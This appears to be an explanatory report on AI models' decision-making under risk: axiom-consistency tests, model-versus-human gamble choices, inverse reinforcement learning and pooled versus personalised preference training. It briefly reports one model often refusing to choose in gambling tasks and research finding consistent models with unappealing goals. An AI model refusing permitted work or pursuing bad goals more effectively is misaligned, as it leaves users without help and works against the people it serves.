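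Another is the budget test. According to Andrews, researchers gave it to GPT-3.5 in 2023 and found average CCEI scores above 0.997, higher than people get in similar experiments. But the budgets covered only two goods, so the test was fairly easy to pass.

The strictest test checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function fit all of a model's bets. A model can pass the budget test but fail this one, because purchases that satisfy GARP can imply contradictory beliefs, as in the earlier example with unknown odds.

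In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered at once. However, the researchers told the models to maximise money in the tests of continuity and independence, so these tests partly measured how well the models followed instructions. In other tasks, a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, came close to maximising average payment. But it strongly preferred bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, and it never gambled when prompted to feel even mild fear.

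Reasoning doesn't make a model consistent about everything. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 never gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone. But in separate comparisons where some factor grew stronger, its probabilities moved in the wrong direction 29% of the time.

### Do models choose like people?

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. They compared each model's choices with the people's and with those of an imaginary agent that always chooses the gamble with the higher average payment.

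The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much like the imaginary agent, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations with the agent below 0.5. Their choices also changed a lot with the order of the options and with whether the wording described gains or losses. People's choices had a correlation of 0.14 with the agent's. None of the leading models chose much like people. The closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with them. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains most of the difference between the two groups.

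We shouldn't conclude from these figures that reasoning models are several times as rational as people. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and Ge and colleagues think the figure for people is low probably because they chose gambles that bring out departures from the theory. The imaginary agent is also a stricter standard than expected utility theory. Joe, whose utility is the square root of the number of dollars, would often choose differently from the agent while obeying every axiom of the theory.

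Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, allowed for different tastes. They asked 12 models, none of which could reason before answering, to choose between investments described by their average return and standard deviation. The models never preferred an investment with a lower return and more risk. Their choices were also nearly always transitive, with scores from 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a perfect 1 for several others.

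The models did worse when the researchers added a third investment that was clearly inferior to the other two, which shouldn't affect how often a model chooses one of the original two over the other. Scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.122 for Gemma 4, which corresponds to the odds between the original options changing by a factor of about 15. The models' rankings of the investments mostly stayed the same, so the change matters most when two options are close.

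All 12 models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster described each model with the formula

value = r − b(s² + r²)

where r is the average return in per cent, s is the standard deviation and b measures risk aversion. This is a form of expected utility. Take a safer investment with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one with 8% and 30%. The estimate of b for Qwen 3 (8B) was 0.0031, which gives values of 4.6 and 5.0, so it should take the riskier one. For Ministral 3 (8B) it was 0.0114, which gives 3.6 and −3.0, so it should take the safer one. These two models differ as Ines and Joe do, in parameters and not in theory.

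### Results for newer models

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models chose a gamble over a sure payment at least 94% of the time when the gamble's average payment was higher, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. Prospect theory was still the best fit for eight of the nine models in the study, partly because most of them preferred the sure payment when the averages were equal. Their loss aversion was weak and inconsistent. As with people, the best-fitting theory may be only slightly better than a much simpler one.

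*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for more recent models. In one experiment, the models chose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The table shows how many sure tokens each model treated as equal to the gamble when choosing for different recipients. A model that chooses by average payment scores about 9.5 instead of 10, because it takes a sure 10 tokens over a gamble that also averages 10.

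| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ignored who would receive the tokens, while the other three were most cautious when the recipient was a person. Neither approach violates the axioms, because a token for a person and a token for a machine are different outcomes. Caution also grew with the stakes, which some utility function could fit as well. Opus 5 would accept a sure amount about 5% below the average for gambles averaging $10, and about 15% below for gambles averaging $10 million. The discount GPT-5.6 Sol would accept rose from zero to about 8%.

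Choices that depend on how the question is presented are harder to reconcile with the theory. The answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed when the researchers reworded the question or reordered the options. Opus 5's valuation of the gamble differed by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the choices together or one at a time. Mikaelson and colleagues call Opus 5 the more stable model, but it has the largest numbers in their table, where larger numbers mean more variation. They also report that its successor, Opus 5.5, very often refused to choose. The refusals could come from a gap in its preferences or from training to avoid gambling.

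Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable because they calculate the average payment, which is the same however someone phrases the question. Older OpenAI models came closer to the average when they could write out their reasoning, which supports this explanation. If it is right, the models' consistency may not extend to decisions where nobody supplies numbers. The experiments used only even odds, so they don't test whether the models would show the common ratio effect.

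The results partly support the prediction for simple gambles, since models that reason come closer to the theory than models that don't. They also suggest that the variety among people is a poor guide to how models choose. Several reasoning models mostly choose the gamble with the higher average payoff, but Opus 5, which is also a capable model, doesn't follow this rule.

### What consistency leaves open

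A designer can use the axioms to find conflicting choices without knowing which choices are right. Andrews suggests also penalising such conflicts during training. But he stresses that a model with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function could pass every test. He cites research from 2025 in which larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals. If a system's goals are bad, making it more consistent may only make it better at pursuing them.

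The axioms also don't determine how cautious an agent should be. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two attitudes to risk, b = 0.0001 and b = 0.0045, and its choices closely matched both targets. It should take the riskier of the two investments above at the first setting and the safer one at the second. Both settings fit expected utility theory equally well, but only one may suit a person about to retire. If she shares Allais's view of certainty, no value of b will suit her, and the designer has to decide whether the agent should follow her preferences or the axioms.

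## What goes wrong when an artificial agent assumes that people maximise expected utility?

An agent that manages money for someone about to retire has to find out what she wants. As Buchanan and Foster point out, nobody can specify her preferences in advance for every decision, so the agent will have to infer some of them from her past choices. To do this, it needs a model of how her choices depend on her preferences. If that model is expected utility theory, the agent's inferences depend on how accurately the theory describes her.

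### From choices to preferences

Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse problem starts with someone's behaviour and looks for the rewards she was pursuing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, trace the first methods to 2000 and 2004. These assumed that people choose nearly perfectly. Since 2008 most researchers have assumed instead that people are noisy maximisers, or "Boltzmann-rational". If option i has utility Uᵢ, a person chooses it with probability

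P(i) = e^(βUᵢ) / (e^(βU₁) + e^(βU₂) + …)

With two options and β equal to 1, this is the logistic model that can imitate the common ratio effect. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) call β the rationality constant in *Human irrationality*. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

The agent infers her utilities from her choices. If she takes the train rather than the flight on eight trips out of ten, the odds are 4 to 1, so β times the difference in utility is most likely ln 4, or about 1.39. The formula allows only for random mistakes that become rarer as the loss of utility grows. If she makes the same serious mistake every time, the agent will conclude that she wants the result.

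Noise of this kind can also hide a person's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster cite a 2018 proof of this by the economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester. Suppose that utility is (1 − e^(−rx))/r, where x is the number of dollars and a higher r means more risk aversion. Someone with an r of 0.01 values a 50% chance of $100 at $38, while someone with an r of 0.1 values it at $7. But if β is 0.1 for both, the formula predicts that the first person will choose a sure $45 over the gamble 61% of the time and the second 62% of the time. The same noise affects the more cautious person's choices more because her utilities are closer together. An agent that saw only how often each person took the $45 could hardly tell them apart.

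### A worked error

Suppose a woman values money in proportion to its amount but weights probabilities as in cumulative prospect theory, with the median exponent of 0.61. She gives a 90% chance a weight of 0.712, so she values a 90% chance of $100 at about $71.

An agent that assumes expected utility has to explain this answer by the shape of her utility function. If it assumes that her utility is the number of dollars raised to some power a, then

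71.2^a = 0.9 × 100^a, so a = ln 0.9 / ln 0.712 = 0.31

This would make her much more cautious than someone with Cramer's square-root utility function, whose exponent is 0.5. The agent then uses the exponent it assigned her to predict what other gambles are worth to her.

| Chance of $100 | Worth to her | Agent's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $71 | $71 |
| 50% | $42 | $11 |
| 10% | $19 | 6 cents |
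| 5% | $13 | Less than 1 cent |

If she held a ticket with a 5% chance of $100, the agent would sell it for a penny.

If the agent had started with the 5% chance instead, which she values at $13, it would have inferred an exponent of 1.48, meaning that she likes risk, and predicted that she would value a 90% chance at $93. An agent that saw both answers could compromise between the two exponents and lower β, but it would then be treating a regular pattern in her answers as carelessness.

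We could let the agent fit any utility function instead of a power function. It could then match her answers for every gamble with a $100 prize, giving $100 a utility of 1, $71 a utility of 0.9, $13 a utility of 0.05, and so on. But it would make errors when the prize changed. She values a 65% chance of $100 at $50, so the agent would give $50 a utility of 0.65. A 90% chance of $50 would then have an expected utility of 0.58, the same as a 58% chance of $100, which she values at $46. But she values the 90% chance of $50 at only $36, so no utility function fits all her answers.

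### Are the weights a mistake or part of what she wants?

An agent that drops expected utility, estimates a person's decision weights and predicts all her choices correctly still has to decide what to do for her. If the weights express her attitude to risk, as Buchak's theory allows, the agent should follow them. If they are a mistake and she wants as much money as possible on average, it should correct for them.

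| Agent's explanation of her answers | Value of a 90% chance of $100 | Value of a 5% chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with an exponent of 0.31 | $71 | Less than 1 cent |
| Weights that express her attitude to risk | $71 | $13 |
| Weights that are a mistake | $90 | $5 |

Suppose someone offers to buy her ticket, which has a 5% chance of paying $100, for $8. The agent should refuse if the weights she gives to probabilities express her attitude to risk, and accept if they are a mistake. Observing more of her choices won't show the agent which explanation is right, because both predict the same choices.

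Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is completely general. They divide a person into her aims and a "planner", which is whatever turns those aims into behaviour, biases included. For any behaviour and any aims, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from those aims. Three explanations therefore always fit:

- She perfectly pursues the aim of doing exactly what she does.
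- She has no aims, and would behave this way whatever the rewards.
- She wants the opposite of what we think and always picks the option that is worst for her.

This ambiguity goes beyond the usual one about utilities, whose zero point and unit we can choose freely. It remains even if the agent knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

Scientists often choose the simplest of many competing explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Reversing both her aims and her planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the explanation that she always chooses the worst option is about as simple as the sensible one. The other two explanations are among the simplest possible, because they need little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible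 explanation also has to specify where she is biased and by how much, which they argue, but do not prove, makes it more complex.

People often work out each other's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. This seems right for dominated gambles, since nearly everyone would call choosing one a mistake. It works less well for Allais's choices, where people disagree about whether there is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite Slovic and Tversky's experiment as evidence that judgements of rationality vary. An agent that uses expected utility to detect errors therefore treats Allais's choices as mistakes, as Savage did, even though some of its clients would disagree.

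### What extra assumptions can help?

An agent could use information about how a person reaches her decisions to infer what she wants. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident play that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but the agent could tell them apart if it knew whether she had calculated her chances from the cards or relied on Bob's manner. This requires knowing what the parts of her decision process represent, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

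Researchers can also study the planner separately by giving people tasks in which their aims are known. If someone agrees to earn as much as possible and still values a riskless sum incorrectly, we can measure her error and correct for it elsewhere. This assumes that she makes the same error when her aims are unknown, an assumption that was the weak point of the similar method Bernheim and colleagues tested.

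Researchers can also test the usual model when they know what people are aiming for. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the Boltzmann formula can't explain what people do when we know their rewards, it can't recover the right rewards from their behaviour. The paper proposes a model that allows for systematic mistakes and adapts to a person over a short series of actions. In experiments, this model predicted people's behaviour better than the Boltzmann formula did, though the paper leaves reward inference to future work.

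An agent doesn't necessarily need a perfect model of how a person chooses. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that tiny biases designed to mislead the agent can cause arbitrarily large errors about a person's aims. But they also show that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Under those conditions, every improvement in a descriptive theory lowers the limit on the agent's error.

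### When mistakes are informative

Biases can make a person's aims easier to infer if the agent knows what the biases are. Someone who never makes mistakes will always take a sure $45 over a 50% chance of $100 if she values the $45 even slightly more, so her choices don't show how strong her preference is. A noisy maximiser's choices show more, because she takes the $45 more often the more strongly she prefers it. With a β of 10, she takes it about 52% of the time if its utility is 0.01 higher than the gamble's, and about 95% of the time if it is 0.3 higher.

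Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people, because researchers don't know real people's aims and so can't check whether an inference about them is right. In one simulation, a driver merged into traffic, and the agent had to work out which of four sets of preferences the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the preferences, so the agent learned almost nothing about them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching this driver gave the agent about as much information as ruling out two of the four possibilities.

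In smaller simulated problems, Chan and colleagues tried eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and random noise. Seven of the eight made inference easier at some level of intensity. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, which changed how people valued gains and losses but not how they weighted probabilities. So we can't tell from these simulations whether the woman's weights would make her aims easier to infer.

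The advantage disappears if the agent has the wrong model. When the simulated people had systematic biases and the agent assumed Boltzmann noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guesses. An agent that assumed the right type of bias often did much better than one that assumed noise, even when it was wrong about the strength of the bias. For real people, this makes it more dangerous to overlook that different theories describe different people than to overlook that people differ in the parameters of a single theory.

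Researchers have paid little attention to helping people who don't maximise expected utility. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) write in their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* that work on interacting with irrational agents has concentrated on opponents. Methods for beating a biased poker player may be of little use to an agent meant to help that player.

### Do language models expect people to be rational?

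A language model can make the same error without anyone programming a theory of choice into it. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict people's choices in the 9,831 gambling problems that Peterson and colleagues had used. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the option with the higher average payment. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's choices than its predictions about people had been.

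The researchers then gave the models 47 descriptions of a person's choices from sets of objects and asked what that person preferred. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those people make from the same choices. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, though they often don't themselves. This makes the error hard to notice, because a rater checking whether a model understands people is likely to make the same assumption.

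All five models date from 2024, so these figures may not hold for current ones. The tendency is also avoidable, since Centaur predicted people's choices well after further training on psychological experiments.

### Pooling many people into one

So far the agent has been learning about one person, but developers usually train language models on judgements from many people. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developers use a version of the Boltzmann formula to give each answer a single score. They then train the model to produce answers with high scores. This method treats any disagreement between raters as noise in one imaginary rater's judgements.

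Suppose three clients rank three holidays.

| Client | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
| 2 | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Cardiff |
| 3 | Amsterdam | Cardiff | Bangkok |

Each client's preferences are transitive and fit the theory. But two of the three prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, two prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam, and two prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff. Their pooled preferences therefore form a cycle, like those of the traveller in the money pump, and no longer fit the theory. The Boltzmann formula can only give all three cities the same score, as if every client were indifferent between them, which hides what each client wants.

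*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) suggests that training on human feedback similarly averages over the raters' attitudes to risk, producing a compromise that leaves out much of the human range. According to the paper, this matters most for personal medical and financial decisions. The explanation is plausible, but the paper says only that such averaging is likely.

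Some evidence suggests that models vary less than people. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people and language-model agents chose where to forage while avoiding predators. The agents were more cautious, and their fitted attitudes to risk varied less (a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.33 for people). Their learning rates varied almost as much as people's (0.29, compared with 0.34). But all the agents ran on the same model, so we would expect them to be alike even if no one had pooled ratings.

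*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compared models at different stages of training. Models trained on human feedback departed further from every utility function the researchers fitted than models trained only to follow instructions. One reason could be that human feedback pools different people's judgements, which together may not fit any utility function. But models that had received neither kind of training also departed further than the instruction-trained models, so pooling can't be the whole explanation.

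Buchanan and Foster note that when many people delegate choices in the same market to one model, the model's attitude to risk influences how the whole market allocates money.

### Keeping people apart

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends learning what each person wants instead. *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (2026) cites a survey that divides the methods into three groups. Some adjust the model during training, some adjust its answers during use, and some build a separate model of the user. USER-LLM, for example, turns a person's past interactions into a list of numbers that the language model uses.

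To find out whether this is better than pooling, researchers have to ask the people concerned. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people whose preferences were already in the PRISM data set each talked to four models: one with no extra training, one trained on everyone's pooled preferences, one with additional weights for that participant's own preferences, and one given a written description of the participant. Comparing the pooled model with the individually weighted one directly tests the value of modelling each person separately. But participants rated how much they liked the conversations, and someone may enjoy talking to a model that would choose the wrong investments for her.

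*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) found that GPT-4o valued gambles at close to their average payments until researchers told it to adopt a personality. Changing its assigned openness to experience had the largest effect on the risks it took. But *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* found that further training changed a model's attitude to risk more reliably than prompts or examples did.

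Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, further trained two small language models to fit 400 invented people, 200 men and 200 women, whose descriptions another language model had written. Before this training, Llama 3 (8B) classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse, compared with 24.5% of the men. But when it valued gambles for them, its answers hardly differed between the sexes or between age groups. The researchers then trained each model to prefer statements that matched a person's classification, such as one expressing a liking for safe investments.

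The training moved the models' attitudes to losses in the intended direction. For people whose descriptions made them cautious about both gains and losses, Llama's loss aversion rose from 0.32 to 0.55. For people who liked both kinds of risk, it fell from 0.42 to 0.16. The exponent for gains barely changed. But even when Llama played someone cautious, its loss aversion stayed below 1, which means that it gave losses less weight than equal gains. A typical person gives losses more weight than that, and the median for Tversky and Kahneman's students was 2.25.

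The classifications used in training also came from the models, so the training may have strengthened a stereotype. In the 30-country experiment by l'Haridon and Vieider, characteristics such as gender and age explained little of the difference in how students weighted probabilities. An agent that guesses a woman's attitude to risk from her sex and age will often be wrong about her, even if it is right about her group's average. Combining a few of her own choices with the population average in a hierarchical model would be more useful.

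A model fitted closely to one person can reproduce that person's mistakes. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a way to personalise language models, warns that such models may amplify biases or reinforce narrow preferences. If the woman's probability weights are a mistake, an agent that learns them perfectly would pay $10 on her behalf for a ticket with a 5% chance of $100, because she values the ticket at $13. Before buying it, the agent could tell her that such tickets pay $5 on average and ask whether she still wants one.
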